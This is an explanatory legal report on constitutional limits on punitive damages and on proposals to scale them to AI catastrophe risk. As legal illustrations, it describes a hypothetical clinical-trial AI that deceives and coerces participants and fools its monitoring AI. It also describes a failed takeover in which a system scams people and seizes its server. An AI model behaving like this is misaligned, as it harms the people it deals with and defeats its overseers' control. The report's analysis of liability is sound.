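# Punitive Damages Scaled to AI Catastrophe Risk and the Due-Process Limits on Their Size

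## What limits does the Constitution place on punitive damages?

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay a plaintiff on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. In the United States, they arise mostly under state tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and a jury usually picks the amount. Some legal scholars now propose that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could have been a catastrophe, its developer should pay punitive damages equal to the catastrophe's expected cost, meaning its cost multiplied by its probability. That sum could be hundreds of times the actual harm.

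The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take property without due process of law, limits awards of that size. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court for the first time struck down a punitive award because it was too large. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Court added that few punitive awards of much more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

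### Compensation, punishment and deterrence

Compensatory damages cover what the plaintiff lost, such as hospital bills, wages, a car's resale value, and sometimes distress. Punitive damages are awarded on top of that compensation. Zubrzycki (2020), in *Punitive Damages in an Era of Consolidated Power*, traces the American practice to two English cases of 1763. In one, the King's ministers had ransacked the home of the politician John Wilkes. The award far exceeded his modest provable losses, partly to punish the guilty and partly to deter others from doing the same. By the mid-nineteenth century, the American Supreme Court regarded such awards as well established and their amount as a matter for the jury.

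Punishment and deterrence lead to different awards. Punishment depends on how badly the defendant behaved, while deterrence is more a matter of calculation. Levy (2003) explains in *The Conservative Split on Punitive Damages* that some wrongs never reach a court and some courts wrongly side with the defendant, so a company that pays only for the harm proved against it pays for less than it caused. The law professors A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whose work Zubrzycki summarises, would raise damages to account for the chance of escaping liability, so that if one wrong in ten leads to a judgment, the defendant in that case pays ten times the harm. Levy also has the opposite worry, that overly large or unpredictable awards can drive good products off the market, since civil defendants, unlike robbers, usually sell something useful.

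### How due process came to limit the size

Before 1989, according to Zubrzycki, the Supreme Court had never suggested that the Constitution limited the size of a state jury's punitive award. That year, in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal*, it held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines does not apply to awards in suits between private parties. But Justices Brennan and Marshall noted in a separate opinion that the decision left a due-process challenge open, and defence lawyers soon brought one.

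The first due-process challenges to the size of punitive awards failed. In *Pacific Mutual v. Haslip* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than four times the compensatory damages, though it said the award may be close to the constitutional line. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in compensatory damages, a ratio of 526 to 1, against an oil company that had brought frivolous lawsuits to cut its royalty payments. The plurality (the largest group of justices who supported the result, but not a majority) considered the company's bad faith, its wealth and the much larger loss its scheme could have caused. It offered no test beyond a general concern for reasonableness.

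### BMW v. Gore and the three guideposts

The test came from a lawsuit over a repainted car. In 1990 Ira Gore, a doctor in Birmingham, Alabama, bought a new BMW for about $40,000. Nine months later a detailer noticed that someone had repainted it. BMW's American distributor had spent $601.37 refinishing the car, probably after acid rain damaged it in transit, without telling anyone. Its nationwide policy was to sell a repaired car as new if the repair cost no more than 3 percent of the suggested price. Gore sued for fraud, and a former dealer testified that a repainted BMW was worth about 10 percent less.

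The case shows each stage at which a court can cut an award. The jury gave Gore $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by the roughly 1,000 refinished cars that BMW had sold across the country. The trial judge refused BMW's request to set the punitive award aside. The Alabama Supreme Court held that the jury should not have counted sales in other states, and reduced the punitive award to $2 million without showing how it calculated that figure. Such a reduction is called a remittitur, and courts often offer it to the plaintiff as the alternative to a new trial. Only 14 of the cars had been sold in Alabama, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote that applying the jury's method to those alone would have produced $56,000.

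By five votes to four the justices found $2 million grossly excessive. Their main concern was fair notice. A person must be able to know in advance which conduct will bring punishment and also how severe the punishment may be. The U.S. Supreme Court named three guideposts for deciding whether a defendant had that notice:

- Reprehensibility, or how blameworthy the conduct was, is perhaps the most important. BMW had caused purely economic harm, endangered nobody's health or safety, and followed a disclosure threshold as strict as any state statute then in force.
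- The ratio compares the punitive award with the plaintiff's harm or potential harm. Here it was 500 to 1, and nothing suggested that BMW's policy had threatened Gore or any other buyer with a larger loss.
- Comparable penalties are the civil or criminal sanctions that legislatures have set for similar misconduct. Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000.

Another Alabama jury had recently heard a similar claim about the same policy, awarded comparable compensation, and given no punitive damages. A company planning its conduct could hardly have predicted that punitive damages for an undisclosed paint job would range from zero to $4 million. As in the earlier cases, the justices declined to turn the ratio into a formula. They added a territorial limit, under which a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place and did no harm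 within the state.

### Fresh review on appeal

*Gore* left open how closely an appeals court should review a trial judge's use of the guideposts, and the Supreme Court settled the question in *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001). A jury had found that Cooper tried to pass off its product as Leatherman's name-brand tool, and awarded $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 90 to 1. The trial judge let the award stand, and the federal appeals court affirmed after asking only whether the judge had abused his discretion, a lenient standard. The Supreme Court sent the case back and required *de novo* review, in which appellate judges apply the guideposts themselves without deferring to the trial judge's conclusion.

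According to Zubrzycki, the justices reasoned that gross excessiveness is a fluid concept that gains meaning only as courts apply it to cases, so appellate courts must decide those cases themselves to clarify the law and keep it uniform. They conceded that a trial judge may be somewhat better placed to judge reprehensibility, but thought appellate judges just as able to assess a ratio and better suited to comparing penalties. When the appeals court reconsidered the case, it cut the punitive award to $500,000, according to MDWiki's *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Leatherman Tool Group, Inc*. A plaintiff with a very large verdict must therefore persuade the appellate judges as well as the jury and the trial judge. Zubrzycki objects that the rule transfers a moral judgment from juries and communities to a small group of appellate judges.

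### State Farm v. Campbell

In 1981 Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans on a two-lane road in Utah and drove into the path of an oncoming car. Its driver, Todd Ospital, swerved to avoid him, hit a vehicle driven by Robert Slusher, and died. Slusher was permanently disabled. Investigators and witnesses soon agreed that Campbell had caused the crash. Slusher and Ospital's estate offered to settle for $50,000, the limit of Campbell's insurance policy. His insurer, State Farm, turned the offer down and chose to go to trial, against the advice of one of its investigators. It assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe and that they didn't need their own lawyer.

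The jury held Campbell wholly at fault and returned a judgment of $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the $135,849 above the policy limit, and its lawyer told the couple they might want to put up for-sale signs. The company eventually paid the full judgment, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith, fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress. At trial they argued that its conduct was part of a national scheme to meet profit targets by holding down payouts, and they presented evidence covering some twenty years and many states. The jury in that suit awarded $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced these to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court reinstated the $145 million punitive award.

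The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, calling the case "neither close nor difficult." It began with reprehensibility, which it said courts should assess by asking whether the harm was physical or economic, whether the defendant showed reckless disregard for health or safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether the harm resulted from malice or deceit rather than accident. The majority accepted that State Farm's treatment of the Campbells deserved some punishment, but found that the Utah courts had punished the company for its business across the country. A defendant should be punished for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, and courts may not include other people's hypothetical claims when calculating the award.

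Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought the majority had left out much of the story. She pointed to testimony that a manager told the adjuster to write in the file that Ospital had been speeding to see a pregnant girlfriend, who did not exist, and to evidence that the company had destroyed old claims manuals while the Campbells' suit was pending. Even with this evidence in the record, the Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensatory award.

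The U.S. Supreme Court again refused to set a fixed limit on the ratio, but it came closer to a number than it had before. It wrote that few punitive awards "exceeding a single-digit ratio" to compensation by a significant margin would satisfy due process in practice. It left room for a higher ratio where an especially egregious act causes only a small economic loss. Where compensation is substantial, however, a punitive award equal to it may be the most that due process allows. The Court considered the Campbells' $1 million in compensatory damages substantial. That award covered eighteen months of distress with no physical injury, and the majority suspected that it already contained some punishment, since much of the distress was outrage at the insurer. The Court dealt only briefly with the third guidepost, comparable civil penalties, because the most relevant one in Utah was a $10,000 fine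 for fraud.

The Utah court had also relied on testimony that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Taken literally, that figure would justify a payment of 50,000 times the harm on deterrence grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the rarity of punishment, like the company's wealth, had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Anyone defending an award based on a deterrence calculation has to address that reasoning.

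The majority suggested that the facts would probably justify punitive damages at or near the amount of compensation, but left the calculation to the Utah courts. In 2004 the Utah Supreme Court settled on about $9 million, which was nine times compensation and at the top of the single-digit range, instead of adopting the suggested ratio of about 1 to 1.

### Objections, and the law since

In *State Farm*, Justices Scalia and Thomas maintained that the Constitution does not limit the size of punitive awards, and Scalia added that no one could apply the case law in a principled way. Justice Ginsburg would have left the matter to the states. She thought a legislature could adopt single-digit and 1-to-1 benchmarks, but that the Court had no authority to impose them.

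Scholars have made similar arguments. Spencer, in *Due Process and Punitive Damages*, argues that neither the guideposts nor the single-digit rule has any basis in due process law. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, accepts the guideposts as guidelines but criticizes how courts use them. She writes that the justices never explained why punitive awards should be measured against compensation, when the size of a plaintiff's loss bears no systematic relation to what punishment or deterrence requires. Lower courts nonetheless "race to ratios", in her account, before they ask what the award was for. Her criticism seems strongest where the plaintiff's loss is a poor measure of the danger the defendant created.

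Many punitive awards exceed a single-digit ratio. Levy found that 31 percent of the punitive awards among the *National Law Journal*'s top 100 verdicts for 2001 and 2002 were more than ten times compensatory damages, and one had a ratio of 1,145 to 1. The Supreme Court appears not to have taken up the size of punitive awards again in 2025 or 2026, so the guideposts and the single-digit statement still govern, and defendants routinely invoke them. In July 2026, a hotel owner asked a federal judge in Georgia to reduce a sex trafficking survivor's $30 million punitive award to $250,000. The owner argued that the larger sum conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, according to Law360's *Hotel Co. Looks To Knock Out $30M Award In Trafficking Case*.

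## What awards do the AI proposals call for, and how far above compensation do they go?

The proposals for very large punitive awards start from the concern that the developer of an advanced AI system might one day cause more harm than it could ever pay for, whereas BMW and State Farm could easily pay for the harm they had done. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the most detailed proposal. In his own example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. With two risk figures he has mentioned elsewhere, the multiple can exceed 800.

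### Why compensation is not enough

An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it, or that no court would remain to order payment. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that there would be nobody to sue after human extinction, and that a somewhat smaller disaster could leave survivors without working courts. Even with the courts intact, he said, a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, leaving most of the damage uncompensated.

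Nobody has established how large a harm insurers could cover. Weil believes that liability policies now cover at most around $10 billion. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value that US regulators put on a life. In his paper, he assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He told Filan that courts should start with a low figure and let developers prove that they can insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would then face punitive damages only for risks of harm above $100 billion.

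Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that beyond the limit, a larger disaster costs the developer nothing extra. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) provides figures that show how much precaution this can discourage. A developer has $5 billion in assets, and its system has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and halves that chance to 1 percent, while a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1 percent. Upgrading from basic to comprehensive therefore costs $190 million and prevents $1.8 billion in expected harm. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so upgrading saves it just $45 million in expected losses, and a developer that cares only about money stops at the basic programme.

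Ramakrishnan sees the problem as a reason to prefer negligence, under which a developer is liable only if it was careless, so it benefits from taking more care. Weil prefers strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and would collect damages for the catastrophe before it happens.

### Charging the near miss

Weil usually explains the idea with an example in which an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug and cannot recruit enough people honestly. Instead of reporting the problem, it deceives and coerces people into taking part. In the version in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), it also fools a weaker but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. Participants suffer severe side effects and sue.

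The system was misaligned: it did things its makers and users did not want. Its misalignment also showed early, whereas a system with larger ambitions might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Perhaps this one had narrow or short-term goals, but the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident of that beforehand, and they presumably thought it was aligned. Weil accepts that a developer with strong reason to believe its system could fail only in small ways may not have risked anything very bad.

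He calls such a case a near miss, meaning a limited harm that a court can compensate, caused in a way that could have led to an uninsurable one. In another of his examples, a failed takeover, a system scams people online to gather resources and perhaps seizes the server it runs on before humans shut it down.

In near-miss cases, Weil would set punitive damages by the expected cost of the catastrophe. In his example, 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1.

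The scheme works only if near misses are common enough. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only ten, the damages would be too small to cover the most extreme risks. At today's $10 billion insurance limit, 1,000 near misses would cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, or a million deaths at $10 million each. Extinction would cost $80 quadrillion at the same value per life. Covering it would take eight million near misses at today's limit, and 80,000 even at Weil's $1 trillion limit.

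### The proposal since 2024

Weil set out the proposal in a draft dated January 13, 2024, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is now titled "Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues in the current manuscript that plaintiffs will find it hard to prove that a particular careless act caused their injury because AI models are opaque, which is one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability.

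The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommended expanding punitive damages to address catastrophic, uninsurable risks. Weil, a fellow there, was still presenting the idea in February 2026, in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026). In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) also propose covering such risks with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

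### The formula

Dividing the award among plaintiffs requires a rule. In February 2024 Weil published one in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, added up over every possible catastrophe.
- CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant's conduct could be expected to cause. A plaintiff who suffered 1 percent of that harm starts with 1 percent of N.
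- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how far the same precautions reduce both. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable injuries.

In the clinical trial, a patient the system deceived would probably have a higher EP than one hurt by an ordinary dosing error. Precautions against deception might also help prevent a catastrophe, while a better dosing check probably would not. The deceived patient would therefore receive more for the same injury.

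The shares add up to N, whatever the size of each. A developer that reduces small injuries without making a catastrophe less likely therefore pays less compensation but expects to pay the same punitive damages, unless it eliminates the small injuries entirely. Weil designed the formula this way so that developers would work on the larger danger. The formula also raises the ratio of punitive damages to compensation as the actual harm falls. If a tenth as many patients are injured and N stays the same, the ratio becomes ten times as high.

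Weil worries that developers might learn to prevent near misses and leave the catastrophic risk in place. Replying to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he wrote that the formula should therefore put heavy weight on elasticity. But the formula uses only relative elasticity, so if every injury in a case had the same weak connection to the catastrophe, EP / EA would equal 1 for each plaintiff and the developer would still owe all of N. A court would need a separate rule to decide whether the connection is strong enough to justify any catastrophe-scaled award.

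### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, but both probabilities come from Weil's interview with Filan. A clinical-trial system injures 1,000 people, and each proves $100,000 of harm, so CT is $100 million. At deployment the system carried a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1 million. Each life counts as $10 million.

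Extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. A million deaths would cost $10 trillion, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of that has an expected cost of $1 billion. N, the sum of the two, is $81 billion. Each plaintiff suffered a thousandth of the compensable harm, and all the injuries have the same elasticity, so each receives $81 million in punitive damages. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 810 to 1, which is 90 times the top of the single-digit range and well above the 526 to 1 that the Supreme Court upheld in *TXO*.

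Almost all of the award comes from the extinction estimate. The table changes that estimate and leaves everything else the same.

| Chance of extinction | N | Punitive damages per plaintiff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 million | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $9 billion | $9 million | 90 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $81 billion | $81 million | 810 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $801 billion | $801 million | 8,010 to 1 |

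With no risk of extinction, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be just above single digits. Dividing the estimated probability of extinction by ten lowers the ratio from 810 to 90, and multiplying it by ten raises the ratio to 8,010. A tenfold disagreement about that probability would be modest among people who study AI risk.

Halving the assumed value of a life halves the ratio to 405 to 1, and Weil notes that tort awards for deaths tend to be lower than the regulators' figure. Counting future generations would raise the ratio. The developer may also be unable to pay, because $81 billion is about eight times the largest insurance policies Weil describes.

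The example also treats the trial injuries as certain to happen. If their probability had been only 1 in 10, the expected compensable harm would have been $10 million, and the formula would give each plaintiff $810 million, a ratio of 8,100 to 1. The developer would have to pay that much in the one case in ten that reached court for its expected punitive damages to equal N. Weil does not account for this when he describes estimating CT by adding up the compensable harm that the system has actually done. That method would charge developers too little whenever the near miss was unlikely.

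### Estimating N

N depends on what the developer knew, or reasonably should have known, when it trained or deployed the system. The jury would ask what expected uninsurable harm a reasonable person with that information would have estimated. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct answer and would let jurors choose a figure within the reasonable range, with the help of expert witnesses.

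Weil suggests building the estimate from model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and tends to do. Evaluators would list specific ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that a capable system would do it, then multiply the two by the size of the harm to get an expected harm. The sum of these expected harms would be a lower bound on N, since the evaluators might have missed some routes to catastrophe. Weil would also have them look at broader warning signs, such as power-seeking, deception and resistance to being shut down.

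The one-in-a-million figure in the example comes from multiplying a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system is capable of causing extinction by a 1 in 1,000 chance that a capable system would do so. Direct testing could hardly confirm a probability that small, because even for a behaviour that evaluators could test safely, they would need about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million. In practice the experts would have to rely on judgment, and Weil acknowledges that experts disagree deeply about how likely these catastrophes are.

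It is also unclear how much the near miss itself should change the estimate. The 2024 draft, as Weil quotes it, lets evaluators use the incident to decide which routes to catastrophe to study, but not to raise the probabilities they assign to those routes, since the developer did not know about the incident at deployment. A few months later, Weil defended the scheme partly by arguing that the way the system failed gives the jury new information about how risky deployment was. The two positions are consistent only if the failure shows what the developer should already have known, which is roughly how he put it to Filan. Jurors who have just heard how a system deceived sick people may find it hard to treat the failure only as evidence of what the developer should have known.

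Weil's first reply to the general difficulty is that any policy meant to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and a regulator would have to make its estimate earlier, with less information. His second is that individual awards can be inaccurate as long as juries are not systematically biased, because developers respond to the average payment they expect. That is a reasonable answer about deterrence, but it does less to address the concern about fair notice in *Gore*.

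### Hanson's multiplier

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, had already proposed a scheme that needs no estimate of the catastrophe's probability. "Foom" is his term for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would be cheap if the risk is low and useful if it is high. Because the scenario requires so many things to go wrong together, he expects there would be many near misses for every full disaster. He would make liability strict, require insurance and set damages by this formula:

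D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the victims' harm. M and F are numbers for policymakers to choose, with M above zero and F above one. N here is a count, unrelated to the N in Weil's formula. It is the number of conditions on a list of eight that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
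- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Each condition multiplies the damages by F. Suppose the clinical-trial system in the worked example met three of them: it acted as an agent, it deceived people, and its owners monitored it negligently. If M is small enough to ignore and F is 2, the developer owes eight times the harm, or $800 million, of which $100 million is compensation and $700 million is punitive damages, a ratio of 7 to 1. If all eight conditions were present, the ratio would be 255 to 1. With three conditions, F would have to be about 9.3 to match the 810 to 1 ratio of Weil's method.

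Hanson's awards could therefore stay within the single-digit range or go far beyond it, depending on numbers he leaves open. His formula would support a defendant's right to notice, because a developer could read the list of conditions and the multiplier before deploying anything. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary and gives every condition equal weight. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide, for example, whether a system that improved itself slightly counts as self-improving. Weil would nonetheless welcome a simpler rule that closely approximated his own, and thinks a legislature could write one into a statute.

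### Where Weil admits that the law would have to change

Weil says openly that current law does not allow much of what he proposes. He concedes these points:

- Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which he expects most plaintiffs in AI cases could not prove.
- Weil knows of no precedent for calculating punitive damages from injuries that did not happen. The extra money in Polinsky and Shavell's method answers for harm that other people really suffered. Calandrillo (2012) likewise argues that defendants who escaped liability before should pay punitive damages even if their conduct was not egregious. Weil would go further and charge for deaths that never occurred.
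- Due process stands in the way of high ratios, though he says that some precedents support them.
- Judges could not easily limit the new punitive damages rule to AI. They could apply strict liability to AI alone by treating the training and deployment of certain systems as abnormally dangerous, as they already treat blasting with dynamite. He considers that a fairly modest step, although Ramakrishnan replies that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on those who merely sell or distribute dangerous things.
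- In almost every state, damages for a death leave out the value of the person's life to that person. Taken literally, the compensation for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because nobody would be left to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would accept that result, but he would have legislatures change the rule.
- Defendants are usually liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. Courts would have to define the kind broadly, as harm from a misaligned system, since almost nobody could foresee the exact way in which such a system would fail.

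He told Filan that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who were much more prestigious than he was, and that nobody should expect courts to follow him. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed, but acknowledged that legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they reform tort law.

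## Is the single-digit ratio a fixed limit?

Anyone defending the 810 to 1 award in the worked example must first show that the single-digit range is not a rule. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote, "We decline again to impose a bright-line ratio". Its sentence about single digits describes what usually happens "in practice", and concerns only awards that exceed the range "to a significant degree". To support this, the majority cited the remark in *Haslip* that four to one might be close to the line, and some 700 years of statutes providing for double, treble or quadruple damages, but it called those ratios instructive rather than binding. Even for the 145 to 1 award before it, the majority described only a presumption against the award, which a plaintiff can in principle rebut.

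Sharkey goes further in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)* and treats the single-digit language as dicta, remarks that were not necessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. She notes that Justice Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, had written in an earlier case that the Constitution "identifies no particular multiplier of compensatory damages as an acceptable limit". But lower courts seldom ignore the Supreme Court's considered dicta, and Sharkey herself complains that they have read too much into the single-digit language.

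The Court has also named three situations in which a higher ratio may be proper. It first listed them in *Gore* and repeated them in *State Farm*:

- A particularly egregious act caused only a small economic loss.
- The injury is hard to detect.
- The harm is not economic, and its value in money is hard to determine.

In each situation, compensation is a poor guide to how much the defendant should pay. A victim with a small or doubtful claim may not bother to sue, and a victim who never discovers the injury cannot sue. The Court has not said how far above nine to one the ratio may go under these exceptions, and it did not apply them to uphold the award in either case.

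### Bedbugs at the Motel 6

About six months after *State Farm*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ratio of 37.2 to 1 in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.* (Posner, 2003). Judge Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote the opinion.

In 1998 an exterminator found bedbugs in several rooms of a downtown Motel 6 and offered to spray the whole building for $500. The motel refused, and later tried to get the work done for free. By 2000 guests were demanding refunds, and a district manager rejected the motel manager's advice to close and spray every room. One guest found insects in three rooms in succession. The motel told its desk clerks to call the bugs ticks, apparently because guests would find that less alarming. In November it put a brother and sister in Room 504, which its records marked as not for rent until treated. It filled 190 of its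 191 rooms that night. The jury awarded each sibling $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages.

The motel's owner argued that due process allowed at most $20,000 in punitive damages per plaintiff, four times the compensation. Posner replied that the Supreme Court had set no such rule and that setting one would be unreasonable. He compared the case to spitting in someone's face, where the harm is slight and hard to price, and an offender who owed only compensation could keep doing it for a small payment. The motel had also profited by hiding the infestation, and Posner wrote that a wrongdoer who is "caught" only half the time should pay twice as much when he is caught.

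Posner also gave a practical reason for allowing the larger award. If punitive damages had been capped at $20,000 per plaintiff, the whole case would have been worth $50,000, and a lawyer working for a third of that would have faced a company worth $1.6 billion that fought every point. Posner thought the company's wealth was relevant only because it could be used to make lawsuits expensive. He conceded that the exact figure was arbitrary. Compensation and punishment together came to $191,000 per plaintiff, or $1,000 for each room in the hotel, which he doubted was a coincidence. But he thought courts should "police a range, not a point", and he found the award within the range partly because Chicago could have revoked the hotel's licence.

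*Mathias* is good authority for going well past nine to one, but much weaker authority for 810 to 1, because Posner limited his own reasoning. He wrote that the considerations behind the spitting example carry less weight when plaintiffs seek punitive damages for "billion-dollar oil spills and other huge economic injuries". A similar ratio also does not guarantee a similar result in the same court. In a later case described by the American Bankruptcy Institute, a jury awarded a borrower $82,000 in compensation under an Illinois consumer-protection statute and $3 million in punitive damages against a loan servicer, a ratio of about 37 to 1, or about 5 to 1 counting the borrower's other compensation. The Seventh Circuit agreed that the jury could punish the servicer but found the amount excessive.

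### The arithmetic of escaping liability

Posner's remark about the wrongdoer caught half the time is a simple case of a general formula. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, and Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, gave it its best-known application to tort law. If H is the harm and p is the chance that the defendant will be held liable for it, then:

- Total damages = H / p
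- Punitive damages = H / p − H
- Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages = (1 − p) / p

Suppose a factory's leak will do $100,000 of damage to a neighbour's well, and there is a 1 in 4 chance that the neighbour will trace it to the factory and win in court. A $60,000 repair would prevent the leak. Society gains from the repair, but a factory that owes only compensation expects to pay $25,000, so it does nothing. If the court multiplies damages by four, the factory owes $100,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages when it loses, a ratio of 3 to 1. Its expected payment is now $100,000, the same as the harm, so the repair is worth making.

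Running the formula backwards shows how small the chance of liability would have to be to justify each of the ratios discussed so far.

| Chance of liability | Ratio the formula produces | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | Posner's illustration |
| 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 | Top of the single-digit range |
| About 1 in 38 | 37.2 to 1 | *Mathias* |
| 1 in 146 | 145 to 1 | *State Farm* jury award |
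| 1 in 811 | 810 to 1 | Clinical-trial example |
| 1 in 50,000 | 49,999 to 1 | Testimony in *State Farm* |

On this theory, a single-digit cap is too low whenever a wrongdoer has less than a 1 in 10 chance of being held liable, as must be true of many concealed wrongs. The table also shows that under-detection alone probably did not justify the *Mathias* award, so the award had to rest partly on Posner's other reasons. He never estimated the motel's chance of being held liable, and 1 in 38 seems low for a motel whose guests were already complaining and collecting refunds.

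The same theory would eliminate many punitive awards. Polinsky and Shavell argue that deterrence ordinarily calls for punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The only other deterrence reason they mention is to take away the illicit gains people get from malicious acts. Calandrillo agrees that very large awards based only on how offensive the conduct was can deter too much and raise prices. In a 2006 Supreme Court brief filed jointly with the Cato Institute, Polinsky and Shavell listed the harms of setting awards too high: wasteful precautions such as needless medical tests, higher prices, more litigation, and the withdrawal of useful goods such as vaccines and private aircraft. They were opposing larger awards against wealthy corporations, but any award above the level that deterrence requires leads to the same harms.

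### From escaped liability to uncollectable harm

Weil relies on the purpose of the multiplier, arguing that catastrophe-scaled awards fit the core rationale for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone would deter too little. A developer that risks a disaster it could never pay for is in much the same economic position as a factory whose leaks nobody traces. Each expects to pay for less than the harm it can be expected to cause, so each will take too little care.

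The formula is harder to carry over. The smaller of the two catastrophes in the worked example would cost $10 trillion, and a developer with only $10 billion of insurance could pay a thousandth of that. Multiplying the judgment by 1,000 would just make it larger, and nobody could collect it. After extinction, p would be zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Weil therefore has to move the charge to near misses, after which a solvent developer and a working court still exist. This makes economic sense if near misses are common enough, but it breaks the link between the punitive award and the injury that the plaintiff has proved. Doubling the plaintiff's loss doubles the punitive damages under Polinsky and Shavell's method, whereas the total under Weil's depends on the catastrophe and would be the same if the patients' injuries had been half as bad.

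This matters for the exception for injuries that are hard to detect. All 1,000 patients in the example discovered and proved their injuries, so for them p is 1 and the multiplier produces no punitive damages. A catastrophe that killed a million people would not be hard to detect either. The difficulty would be collecting the money, and the Court has named no exception for that. A lawyer could argue that the reason behind the exception still applies, since in both situations the wrongdoer expects to pay too little. That is a fair analogy, but to accept it a court would have to extend the exception and then apply it to a ratio far above any in *Mathias*.

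Ordinary under-detection could still matter in an AI case. Weil's clinical-trial system conceals its methods from the people in charge, and patients might attribute their symptoms to the illness. If only one such trial in five were detected, the standard multiplier would justify punitive damages of $400,000 per patient, a ratio of 4 to 1. That ratio is well within single digits, but the award is only about a two-hundredth of the $81 million that Weil's formula produces.

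The probability of a catastrophe is also hard to prove. A court can sometimes estimate how often a wrong goes undetected by comparing complaints with refunds, inspection records or customer surveys. In *Mathias*, the motel's own files would have provided some of this evidence. No such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the jury would be relying on expert judgment for nearly all of the award.

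### The 1-in-50,000 argument

*State Farm* is the strongest authority against a deterrence multiplier. The Utah Supreme Court had defended the $145 million punitive award by citing testimony that the company would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Multiplying the Campbells' $1 million in compensatory damages by 50,000 would have produced total damages of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award even though it was less than a third of 1 percent of that amount.

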